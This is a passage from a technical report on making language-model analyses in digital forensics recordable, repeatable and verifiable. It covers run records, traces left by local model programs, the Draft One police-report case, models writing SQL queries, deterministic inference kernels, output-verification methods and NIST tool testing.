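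Even a fixed version name is a weaker identifier than a hash, because the provider can change the filters, hidden instructions or serving software around the model without changing the name. Many recent models generate long reasoning before they answer, and providers may return only a summary of it or none of it. The run record then lacks text that may have affected the answer.

Providers eventually retire models, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the run. An examiner who expects a trial in two years should therefore do any repeat runs and validation while the model is still available. The stored outputs will still allow an audit after the model is retired.

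The customer can usually fix the prompts, the tools, the requested model version and any settings the provider exposes. They can also keep every request and response, including any version information or request number returned. Terms on model retirement and data retention vary by provider and contract and can change, so the examiner should save a dated copy of the terms that applied to the run.

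The provider may not have a copy of the conversation, so relying on one is risky. Jeong, Lee and Park (2025) explain in *LangurTrace* that most requests from local applications to hosted models are stateless. The application stores the conversation on the user's computer and sends it again with each request, and the provider typically does not keep it as a continuing conversation, though some services retain limited logs. When the conversation takes place in a web browser, the provider normally stores the history.

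### What local programs leave on disk

With a local model, the examiner can archive the weights and the program and run both again years later. The weight file's hash matters because the same model often comes in several quantized versions, which use less precise numbers to save memory and can give different answers.

In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) ran ten prompts through each of three popular programs for running local models (Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp) on Windows and Linux, then shut the machines down and searched the disks for traces. The study concerns suspects' computers, but an examiner's own workstation would contain the same traces.

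| Program | Recovered from disk | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | All prompts and answers, with times, model and settings | The exact text sent to the model, unless the user saves a live log |
| Ollama | All prompts typed at the command line | Answers; prompts from other applications are not in this history |
| llama.cpp | Prompts included in the launch command | Everything typed in interactive mode |

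Ollama is better at identifying the model than at recording the conversation. For each model, it keeps a manifest, a small file that lists the SHA-256 hash of every component. According to Jeong and colleagues, the components include the weights, the parameters and the template that formats the prompt. A copy of the manifest would work very well as the model line of a run record.

Users can also delete the traces. Murtuza describes LM Studio's chat files as highly recoverable from unallocated disk space, but Jeong and colleagues deleted 50 LM Studio chats through the application and recovered none. They recovered 29 of 50 from another program, Chatbox. A third program, Jan, kept a detailed log that contained the user's conversations and, in plain text, the keys to their hosted accounts. An examiner who archives such a log should first remove the keys from the working copy.

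These programs store what is convenient for their users, and an update can change what they store. An examiner should have separate software write the run record and treat the program's own files as a backup.

### Draft One and California's SB 524

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells a product called Draft One that turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft police report. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that it is accurate, and submits it or copies it into the department's records system.

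In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not save its drafts, so the original disappeared once an officer copied the text elsewhere and closed the window. Logs recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words came from the model. If a report described a "threatening gesture", nobody could later tell whether the officer had seen one or the model had inferred it from the audio.

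An Axon product manager said Draft One was designed not to save its original drafts because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that officers who use word processors do not have to save every draft. EFF answered that a word-processed report has one author, whereas Draft One's text comes from the company's system before the officer edits it. EFF's argument is stronger because the purpose of keeping the draft is to separate the system's text from the officer's edits.

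Some departments could not list the reports involved. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from a period of about four months because its reports carried a standard disclosure that staff could search for.

Axon said it had built safeguards into Draft One to make its use "visible at every stage". The logs supported part of that claim because they recorded when an officer used the product, but they could not show what the model had written.

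California then passed SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Police1. Under the law, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 524*, police reports written with AI must disclose this and name the program. The agency must keep the first AI-generated draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage the report was based on.

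Axon has since added a setting that keeps original drafts. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), it is off by default so that departments can update their policies first. A second setting deletes drafts when the related footage reaches the end of its retention period. A California department that keeps reports longer than footage would need to turn the first setting on and leave the second off.

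With the saved draft, a reader can compare the model's text with the signed report, which was impossible before. But much of the input is still missing. Officers can dictate or type extra details before the model writes the draft, and Draft One logs that they did so but doesn't store what they said or typed. Departments can also let officers generate a draft from these details alone, with no footage. In that case the department could keep the first draft, the officer's name and the final report, as SB 524 requires, and still have no record of the account the officer gave the model. The audit trail would add only the type of incident, the level of charges and whether there was an arrest.

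## Having the model write queries and scripts that can be rerun

Even with a full run record, a colleague may be unable to reproduce the model's answer. An examiner can avoid much of this problem by asking the model for code instead of an answer. The model writes a database query, a search pattern or a short script, and a conventional program runs it on the evidence. The finding then rests on the code and its output, and anyone can rerun the code without the model.

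### From question to finding on Reed's phone

Phone apps usually keep their data in SQLite, a compact database format. A modern iPhone contains dozens of these databases, according to Plascencia's *Practical SQL Queries for Digital Forensics*. Examiners retrieve rows from them with SQL, the standard query language.

Suppose the parser has saved Reed's records as a SQLite database with two tables. The "contacts" table holds C-23, and the "events" table holds the call and the messages. The examiner gives the model the question, Reed's time zone and the schema, which is the list of tables and their columns. The model doesn't need to see any of the rows. It might write this query:

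```sql
SELECT e.item, e.type,
       datetime(e.time_utc, '+1 hour') AS local_time,
       c.item AS contact
FROM events AS e
JOIN contacts AS c ON e.number = c.number
WHERE c.name = 'Novak'
  AND date(e.time_utc, '+1 hour') = '2025-03-14'
ORDER BY e.time_utc;
```

The JOIN line pairs each event with the contact that has the same number. The WHERE condition keeps only events with Novak on 14 March, after adding an hour to convert the stored time to Reed's. The examiner reads the query and runs it on a read-only copy of the database, so that it cannot change anything. SQLite returns two rows:

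| item | type | local_time | contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-88 | Call | 2025-03-14 18:32:00 | C-23 |
| M-412 | Message | 2025-03-14 19:05:00 | C-23 |

M-415 is absent because the extra hour moves it to 00:40 on 15 March. The examiner can now report a call at 18:32 and a message at 19:05 with the number saved as Novak, citing the three items and the saved query. SQLite copied the item labels from the database, whereas a model that answers directly can get them wrong. A model could also get them wrong when writing up the rows, so writing them up by hand or with a template is safer.

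Code also makes some mistakes easier to trace. Suppose the model had left "+1 hour" out of the WHERE condition. The query would cover 14 March in UTC, which by Reed's clock ran from 01:00 on 14 March to 01:00 on 15 March. It would wrongly return M-415 and miss any contact in the first hour of Reed's day. Anyone who knows SQL could find the cause in that one line.

### AutoDFBench

This design is only useful if models can write correct code. *AutoDFBench* (Wickramasekara, Densmore and colleagues, 2025) tested five models by having them write programs that search disk images for text, a very common forensic task. The images and correct results came from NIST's tool-testing programme.

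For each test, software sent the model a request in ordinary language and some general instructions. It extracted the code from the reply, ran it on an image of about 2 GB and compared the hits with the known answers. The researchers used 121 cases, two sets of instructions, two programming languages and ten repetitions, for a total of 24,200 tests across the five models.

They scored each test with F1, which combines precision, the share of returned items that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the program returned:

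*F1* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect search scores 1, and a search that finds nothing correct scores 0.

| Model | Average F1, 105-word instructions | Average F1, 418-word instructions | Best attempts, 418-word instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.411 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.427 |
| WaveCoder | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.379 |
| StarCoder2-Instruct | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.197 |
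| Llama 3 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.165 |

These scores are terrible: GPT-4o and WaveCoder had the highest number of perfect searches, with only 11 each in 4,840 runs. The last column, which takes the best attempt at each case, suggests that the models could sometimes write useful code but rarely did. The size of the gap between the average and best scores is uncertain, because Claude's average is less than a tenth of its best score, which is impossible for an average of ten scores that include the best one. The two columns must therefore come from different sets of runs or different calculations.

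All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to current systems, which can handle much longer programming tasks. The models also had to write each program in one attempt, whereas a current coding agent can run its code, read the error message and try again.

*AutoDFBench 1.0* (Wickramasekara, Mihiranga and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to deleted files, the Windows registry, SQLite databases and file carving, which recovers files from raw data. The benchmark now has 63 test cases and 10,968 scenarios. The paper's experiments check the scoring system with known answers and conventional tools, and do not include new scores for language models.

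### Models that write SQL for phone databases

*AI-based automated SQL query generation for SQLite databases in Mobile forensics* (Pawlaszczyk, Bodach and Engler, 2026) describes ForSQLiteLM, a small model trained to turn examiners' questions into SQL. The model can run on a laptop, so examiners don't have to send anything to an outside provider. The forensic tool FQLite added AI query writing in version 4.0.

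Pawlaszczyk's model card for an early version, *ForensicSQL-Llama-3.2-3B* (2026), reports correct queries for 79 of 100 test questions. The model got 33 of 35 easy questions right but only 21 of 34 hard ones, and 18% of its queries named columns that did not exist. Pawlaszczyk's later card, *DigitalForensicsText2SQLite*, gives a score of 93, compared with 95 for GPT-4o and 35 for the same model before training. (The card's breakdowns by difficulty and by type of app both add up to 91, which also fits its stated gap of four points to GPT-4o, so 91 may be the right figure.)

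A query counted as correct only if it ran and returned exactly the same rows as a reference query. Of the 100 queries, 94 ran, and only one to three of those returned the wrong rows. The other six failed with an error, which is much safer because the examiner knows something is wrong. Software can also send the error back to the model for another attempt, which rescued seven queries in the test.

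The card still describes the model as a drafting assistant and tells users to have someone who knows SQL review every query. Review is sensible even with a score of 93, because a faulty query can pass on a small test database and still return the wrong rows from a full phone.

### Queries that run but miss rows

In *Structural Inference in Undocumented Mobile Databases*, Khatiwala, Patel and Xu (2026) got much worse results when a model had to work out how a real app's tables were connected. They gave GPT-4.1 the schemas of Android's text-message database and Snapchat's main database and asked the same 12 questions about each. Two experienced examiners wrote the reference queries.

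GPT-4.1 got perfect scores on five of the text-message questions. One of these asked for all messages exchanged on 29 January 2020, which is very similar to the question about Reed. On Snapchat, GPT-4.1 scored zero on the same question and got no perfect scores.

| Snapchat question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers that appear in messages | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Messages with possible verification codes | 1.00 | 0.04 |
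| Unread messages | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Messages grouped by conversation | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Messages on 29 January 2020 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the search for verification codes, the query returned only correct rows but missed 96% of the relevant ones. An examiner who checked every cited row would not have discovered the omission.

The databases probably explain most of the difference from Pawlaszczyk's results, since GPT-4o, an older model from the same company as GPT-4.1, scored 95 there. The example on Pawlaszczyk's card has two small tables with fairly readable column names. Snapchat's database has many similar tables, and its identifiers are not consistent between them. Some of the zeros may also be too harsh. For example, one question asked for periods of "unusually high" messaging activity, which a reasonable query could define differently from the reference.

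The same thing could happen on Reed's phone. Suppose the messaging app stores Novak's number with a country code and the contact list stores it without one. The JOIN line finds no match for M-412 and drops it without reporting an error. The query then returns only the call every time anyone runs it.

Khatiwala and colleagues recommend loosening the filters to see what else appears, trying other columns that could link the tables, and checking each join separately. On Reed's phone, the examiner could remove the join and the name condition and list every event on 14 March. M-412 would then appear under a number that looks almost the same as Novak's. Some software also limits the number of rows returned, as the researchers' own system did when a query set no limit, so the examiner should check whether the result has reached that limit.

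Even a correct query reads only the current contents of the tables. Wickramasekara and colleagues explain that deleted rows can survive in unused parts of a SQLite file or in the journal files beside it. An examiner who wants to report that there was no other contact also needs to run a recovery tool.

### The Model Context Protocol

The AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a standard way to connect models to other programs. An MCP server connects to a program and gives the model a list of functions with names and descriptions. To call one, the model replies with its name and the values to use. The server runs the function and returns the result, and the model continues from there.

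Hilgert and colleagues, who work at the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, argue that the choice of functions determines how much a model can get wrong. They use the term "inference constraint level" for how tightly a server restricts the model's own interpretation. Their main example is a request to list the deleted files on a disk image with The Sleuth Kit, a set of forensic commands:

| Function on offer | What the model still has to do |
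|---|---|
| run_tsk_command() | Choose the right command, write its options and interpret the output |
| get_fls_output() | Know that the "fls" command lists deleted files, and spot the asterisks that mark them |
| list_deleted_files_using_fls() | Choose this function |

For Reed's phone, a permissive server would let the model run any SQL. A stricter one could offer a function called list_contacts(name, date, utc_offset), containing a query that someone had already tested. The model would supply only "Novak", the date and a UTC offset of one hour, and the examiner could quickly check those three values. But someone has to write and test a function for every kind of question, and an unusual case may need one that does not exist.

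A server can also log each call with its values, output and time. Hilgert and colleagues think this can make an analysis more transparent and reproducible, but stress that this is not automatic. A server may call another language model, which brings back the original problem. A server can also change its functions while running, so the examiner should record its version and the function descriptions. Many general-purpose database servers can change data as well as read it, which makes them unsafe for evidence. Like any run record, the log cannot prove that the model used the data.

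The case for narrow functions is convincing but theoretical. The paper includes no experiment measuring how many errors they would prevent.

### What a colleague can repeat

A saved query should return the same rows from the same file, with a few exceptions. One sample request on Pawlaszczyk's card asks for messages from "the last 7 days". If the model uses SQLite's current-date function, the query will count back from whatever day someone runs it, and will probably return different rows at trial. The examiner should replace the function with fixed dates. Scripts also depend on software libraries. The AutoDFBench environment had about 180 libraries and dependencies, so the examiner needs to save their versions along with the code.

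*Resilience of forensic evidence acquisition under database schema drift* (2026) reports that even minor changes between versions of an app can break a query or make it miss new types of record, so a query that works on one phone may not work on another. Messaging and social media apps changed the most.

The step where the model writes the query is harder to repeat. Adding the app's name to the prompt lowered ForSQLiteLM's score from 93 to 88, so a second examiner who words the question slightly differently may well get a different query. Rerunning the first examiner's query would not reveal this, because it would only repeat any mistake in it.

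The second examiner can test reproducibility better by starting from the question, getting a new query and comparing its rows with the original's. If only one list includes M-415, the examiners can trace the difference to the missing hour and settle which list is right. If two separately written queries agree, that is fairly good evidence, though both could still miss a deleted message.

Someone also has to interpret the rows. K-88 records a 95-second call from the number saved as Novak, but no query can establish who was speaking.

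### Tasks that need the model to read

Tone and intent are hard to capture in a query. "Ten minutes away" could come from a friend running late or from someone making a threat. SQL can find every message that contains the word "kill", but many of these will be jokes, and it will miss threats that don't use the word. If the examiner asks a model to judge the messages instead, there is no code for a colleague to rerun.

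Open-ended searches are also a problem, because the examiner has to know what to ask for. In Murtuza's *Scout* (2025), models read emails and network traffic directly and suggest which files an investigator should look at first. Investigators can run a model several times because different attempts may uncover different facts. This helps them decide where to look, but they need a more repeatable method to support a finding.

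In *A Symbolic-Neural Framework for Context-Aware Evidence Extraction from Mobile SQLite Databases*, Khatiwala, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 read database rows one at a time. It extracted items such as phone numbers, timestamps and messages, and software linked each item to its table and row. The system scored an F1 of 0.967 with column names and source details included, and 0.728 without them. About 98% of the rows came from WhatsApp, and the system did worse on other apps. On one iPhone image, it missed 41 of 116 timestamps.

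Ordinary search patterns had removed 63% of the rows before the model saw them, and the F1 score excludes anything lost at that stage. The researchers required the patterns to catch at least 90% of phone numbers, email addresses and times in samples. For names, street addresses and free text, which have no fixed form, they accepted 50%.

An examiner can still use code for part of a task that needs judgement. To count threats from Novak, the examiner could use a query to select all of Novak's messages, have the model label each one as a threat or not, and use a script to count those labelled as threats. A colleague could then rerun the selection and the count exactly, and read the messages to check the labels.

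## Making the model give the same output twice

If the model has to judge the messages itself, as when looking for possible threats, a second examiner has no query to rerun and must try to get the same answer from the same model. Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed is not enough, because both settings apply only after the model has computed its scores, and those scores can differ between runs.

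### Why the order of addition matters

A language model computes its scores by multiplying and adding many numbers. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with between two and three significant digits.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the numbers 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 to show that the order of addition can change the total. In BF16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1.0016, which rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds back to 1. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125.

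FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, gives roughly 1.0043 in both orders. Such differences are much smaller and rarer in FP32, but they still occur. For example, the FP32 sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depends slightly on the order of addition.

### How other users' requests change the answer

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many additions at once on separate cores. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He argues that language models' output varies mostly for reasons other than the unpredictable order in which the cores finish, which is a common explanation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. However, the result for one row of a matrix was different when it was multiplied alone than when it was multiplied together with 2,047 other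 rows.

This matters because a server handles requests from several users in a batch. The busier the server, the larger the batch, and the software chooses the fastest way to do each calculation for that size. In a large batch, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. In a small one, that would leave cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine their subtotals. In the example above, a single core that starts from 1 would get 1, while two cores that split the sum could get 1.0078125. The answer about Reed's phone can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

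These differences are usually too small to matter unless two tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different set-up, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose it instead. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the shifts on four models and found that they were largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. They suggest that the probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how unstable an answer is. Examiners should save those probabilities if their software allows it, because a near-tie between "14" and "15" in a date means that another run could give a different date.

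Once one token changes, the model computes every later token from a different text. For *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then repeated them on a busy server. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the combined effect by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City".

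Both birthplaces are right, since Queens is part of New York City. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured how often the substance changes by giving two models 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. One model's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, while the other's text changed on 484 and its final answer on 16. Overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.3 percentage points, so an examiner who looked only at accuracy would have missed the changed answers. Most of the variation was harmless rewording, but 33 changed answers in 1,319 would be too many to ignore in a criminal case.

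### Batch-invariant kernels

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. It is batch-invariant if it gives a request the same result regardless of the other requests in the batch. On a single GPU, only three of the model's operations need special kernels, because only these add up long lists of numbers.

Normalisation, which keeps the model's internal values within a manageable range, involves summing their squares. To keep the result the same between runs, one core does the whole sum for each token, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle.

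Standard matrix multiplication software switches between methods depending on batch size. Thinking Machines Lab used one method for every size, which was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues ran the lab's kernels on their own GPU and measured a 63% drop in peak speed.

Attention, the operation that relates each new token to the earlier ones, is harder to make batch-invariant. When the text is long and the batch is small, one core would take too long to compute the sum, so the software splits it into pieces. The standard software varies the number of pieces with the load, while the batch-invariant version fixes their size. With 1,000 earlier tokens, the batch-invariant version always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas the standard software might make four pieces of 250 one time and two of 500 another. The batch-invariant version must also lay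 out the earlier tokens in the same way whether it processed them all at once or in stages.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. To measure the slowdown, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with a smaller model. This took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with a better attention kernel. The examiner gets a repeatable answer, but it doesn't show how close the model came to writing a different one.

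### Higher precision and LayerCast

Yuan and colleagues tried to make the rounding errors smaller instead. They tested four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. One test was AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. FP16 is a 16-bit format with slightly more digits than BF16.

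| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and so have more chances to diverge. The 9.15 points amount to fewer than three problems out of 30. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in BF16, although more than 90% of its responses differed somewhere, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

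FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before the software uses it. All the arithmetic happens in FP32, but only a small part of the model is in the larger format at a time. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. It probably saves much less time than memory, because the arithmetic is the same as in FP32.

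Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical text on one set-up, while higher precision makes matching text likely across different set-ups. An examiner who wants a colleague with another type of GPU to get the same answer should therefore consider FP32 or LayerCast, although Yuan and colleagues tested them only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Deterministic modes in current software

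SGLang and vLLM, two of the most widely used programs for serving open models, now have deterministic modes built on batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode. In one test of 50 trials with the same prompt, the normal mode gave 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode gave one. Answers took 34% longer on average in deterministic mode.

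SGLang's mode also accepts a seed for each request, so runs at a higher temperature can be repeatable too. The seed sets the random numbers for that request alone, whatever else is in the batch. But Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers changed whenever another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling method, so temperature zero is the safer choice on a shared server.

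Setting VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1 turns on batch-invariant mode in vLLM. The feature is still in beta, according to the vLLM documentation page *Batch Invariance*. The developers have tested it on many models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and warn that it may be slower.

In Xin and colleagues' tests on four GPUs, the two deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Some of the largest gaps came from overloaded servers, where requests arrived faster than the software could finish them. Their own system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast kernels, many of which are already batch-invariant, and holds constant the few values that the software would otherwise use to switch between them. *CoRun* (2026) describes another way to keep most of the fast kernels, by padding batches with dummy entries so that the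 model always receives the same shapes.

Speed may hardly matter to a forensic laboratory. Run R-7 on Reed's phone took six seconds, so even a tenfold slowdown would add less than a minute. An examiner with a local model may not need a special mode, because sending one request at a time on an otherwise idle machine keeps the batch size constant. The software may still reuse stored calculations from an earlier prompt that began with the same words, which can change how it groups the sums. The examiner should turn off that cache or empty it before each run.

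### LLM-42's method of checking and rolling back

On a busy server, a batch-invariant mode slows down every request even if only one user needs repeatable output. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, one of which needed deterministic output. SGLang produced 931 tokens a second in its normal mode and 415 in its deterministic mode. Their alternative, LLM-42, produced 911.

LLM-42 first generates a short run of tokens with the ordinary fast kernels. It then checks them by running them through the same model again in a block of fixed size, padded if necessary, so that the software always adds the numbers in the same order. If the check produces the same tokens, LLM-42 releases them to the user. For example, if the fast pass produced "called Reed at home" but the check produces "from" in place of "at", LLM-42 keeps "called Reed from", discards "at home" and continues from there. It also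 replaces the stored calculations from the fast pass with those from the check, because small errors in the originals could affect later tokens.

Checking a block is much faster than generating it because the model can process all the tokens at once. More than half of the requests needed no correction. When every request had to be deterministic, LLM-42 recomputed at most 11% of the tokens in any of eight workloads.

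Detent's developers later moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and compared it with Detent in a benchmark that sent 4,096 requests at set rates of 12 to 18 a second. When 2% of requests were marked as deterministic, LLM-42's typical response took 15% to 20% longer than Detent's. When all were marked, it took four to five times as long. LLM-42 is therefore best suited to servers where very few users need repeatable output. Its practical advantage is that it reuses most existing kernels unchanged.

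### What hosted services allow

Customers of a hosted service cannot switch on batch-invariant kernels themselves. Some providers have offered a seed instead. OpenAI describes its seed as a best effort and does not guarantee identical output. Each OpenAI response includes a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when the company updates its serving set-up. If the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all match, the outputs should be mostly identical. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, warns that some variation is fairly common even then.

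A seed controls random draws but not the batch size or the order of addition. The seed setting may also be discontinued. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum reports that the newer interface has no seed setting and that the older one marks it as deprecated. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature setting either. An examiner should check the documentation for the exact model and save a copy, because a run record that shows a request for temperature zero doesn't prove that the service applied it.

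For now, an examiner who needs identical text should use an open model on controlled equipment. With a hosted model, the examiner can realistically aim to reproduce the findings but not the exact wording, and only for as long as the provider keeps the model available.

### Checking a recorded answer without regenerating it

A colleague who has the original prompt and the model's weights can check a recorded answer against the model without generating it again. They run the prompt and answer through the model in one pass and see whether the model would have chosen each recorded token. This is faster than generating text, and a small rounding difference that changes one choice does not affect later ones, because the model predicts each token from the recorded text before it.

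Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a version that needs only the text, the settings and the seed. Many programs draw a token by adding random noise to every score and taking the highest total. The seed lets the checker recreate the same noise and calculate a gap for each token:

*gap* = (*zᵥ* + *T* × *gᵥ*) − (*zᵣ* + *T* × *gᵣ*)

Here *z* is a token's score, *g* is its noise and *T* is the temperature. *v* marks the token the checker would have chosen, and *r* marks the recorded token. If *v* and *r* are the same token, the gap is zero. At temperature zero the noise disappears, so the checker does not need the seed.

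In the earlier example, "called" scored 2, "phoned" 1.5 and "messaged" 0. If the record contains "called", the gap under greedy decoding is zero. If someone has changed it to "messaged", the gap is 2, which is far too large for rounding to explain. A gap of 0.01 would probably be a harmless near-tie.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider had used the right settings. By averaging the gaps, they could detect a model compressed to 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, and the smallest were hard to detect when the original and the check ran on different types of GPU. The answer about Reed's phone is only a few dozen tokens long, so an examiner would need to check many outputs from the same system to detect a subtle change in the model. One very large gap in a short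 answer would still be worth investigating, although the tests covered wrong settings and software faults rather than edited records.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that saves a fingerprint of the model's internal values as it runs. For every 32 tokens, it takes the 128 largest values from the final layer, because rounding affects these least, and compresses them into 258 bytes, so a 500-token answer needs about 4 kilobytes. A checker recomputes the values and accepts small differences. In the paper's experiments, the method always detected a different model, prompt or number format, and never raised a false alarm when the GPU type changed. Karvonen and colleagues found it less effective at detecting smaller changes, such as compressed weights.

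A matching TOPLOC fingerprint shows that the claimed model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that someone could write an answer by hand, run it through the model and save a valid fingerprint. This is harder to do with DiFR, which checks the choice of each token, because a handwritten answer would usually contain many tokens that the model would not have generated.

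Neither method shows whether the answer is right. If the model wrongly included M-415 in the list for 14 March, the answer would still pass both checks. They also cannot detect whether someone tried 20 seeds and kept the most convenient result, which is another reason to log every run.

Outsiders can use these methods only if they have the weights. They can therefore check open models running on someone else's servers, which can be very useful. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests by Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2, in which the model's tool use on some companies' services was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version. With a closed model, the owner has to cooperate. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that an auditor send ordinary-looking requests, then require the owner to provide a mathematical proof about how the system computed the responses. This would test whether the service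 generally runs the model it claims to, which is a weaker check than verifying a specific answer in a case file.

If the original system was fully deterministic and the colleague has a matching one, no tolerance is needed. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that works this way on a fixed type of GPU. The checker reruns the request and compares the bytes.

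### New equipment, live data and agents

A system that matches the original may be hard to find by the time of a trial. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version can change the results, even when each set-up gives consistent results on its own. Detent's guarantee covers only one combination of model, equipment, software and fixed values. The number of GPUs can matter too. When SGLang's mode first appeared, it was deterministic only on one or two GPUs.

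In this report's terms, a deterministic mode makes an analysis repeatable but not necessarily reproducible. An examiner who archives the weights and the software should also record the type and number of GPUs. If the laboratory replaces its GPUs before the trial, it is more realistic to recompute the probabilities and check that they match the originals within some tolerance than to expect identical text.

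None of this helps if the input changes. A model that searches the web may find that a page has new text or has disappeared. Even a prompt that includes today's date will be different tomorrow. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a seed cannot keep a web page or a database row the same.

Agents, which are systems that let a model choose and carry out a series of steps, can turn a small difference between runs into a large one, because each step depends on what the agent found in the previous one. Suppose an agent starts by searching the calls and messages on Reed's phone for the name "Novak". It finds nothing, because those rows contain only a number, and it may report that there was no contact. In another run, one different token makes it look in the contact list first. It finds the number ending in 4471, searches for that and discovers the call.

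Hydari and Iqbal recommend working from snapshots of the data, or recording each tool's output and supplying it again during a replay. The examiner can take these outputs from the run record. For web searches, the examiner should save the pages themselves, since a link may lead to something else by the time of the trial. A replay from saved outputs works only while the agent makes the same requests as in the original run. If it makes a new request, there is no saved output to supply, and the examiner should stop the replay and record where the two runs diverged.

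## Validating the system on cases with known answers

A deterministic mode can make a model repeat its answer about Reed's phone word for word, but that answer may be wrong. To find out how often the system is wrong, the examiner has to run it on cases with known answers. Laboratories already test disk imagers, parsers and search tools this way.

### NIST's tool-testing programme

The Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme at NIST has tested forensic software and hardware since 2002. NIST's *General Test Methodology for Computer Forensic Tools* (2001) set the order of work: requirements, test assertions, test cases, a test method and a report.

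A committee of law enforcement representatives first chooses a type of tool, such as text search programs. Staff examine the available products and separate the core features they all share from the optional ones. They then write requirements, for example that the tool must find a word in a deleted file. NIST posts the draft online for peer review and public comment.

Next, staff turn the requirements into test assertions, which are conditions to check after running a test. Each assertion leads to at least one test case with a procedure and expected results, as NIST's *Forensic String Searching Tool Test Assertions and Test Plan* (2018) explains.

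The data for the search tests are designed to expose errors in the tools. Lyle and colleagues describe disk images in which the word "DireWolf" appears 15 times, in places such as active files, deleted files and unallocated space. Each copy has its own ID number, so the tester can see which ones a tool missed. The images also contain "WOLF", "wolf" and "WereWolf", because a faulty tool might return "WereWolf" in a whole-word search for "Wolf".

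The tester runs the tool, compares its hits with the expected list and writes a report, which the Department of Homeland Security publishes. NIST also puts test images online for other laboratories. AutoDFBench drew on NIST's search tests.

NIST bases its requirements on how existing products behave, because no agreed standard specifies what they must do. A tool can therefore pass every test and still be unsuitable for a particular job.

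### Errors in conventional tools

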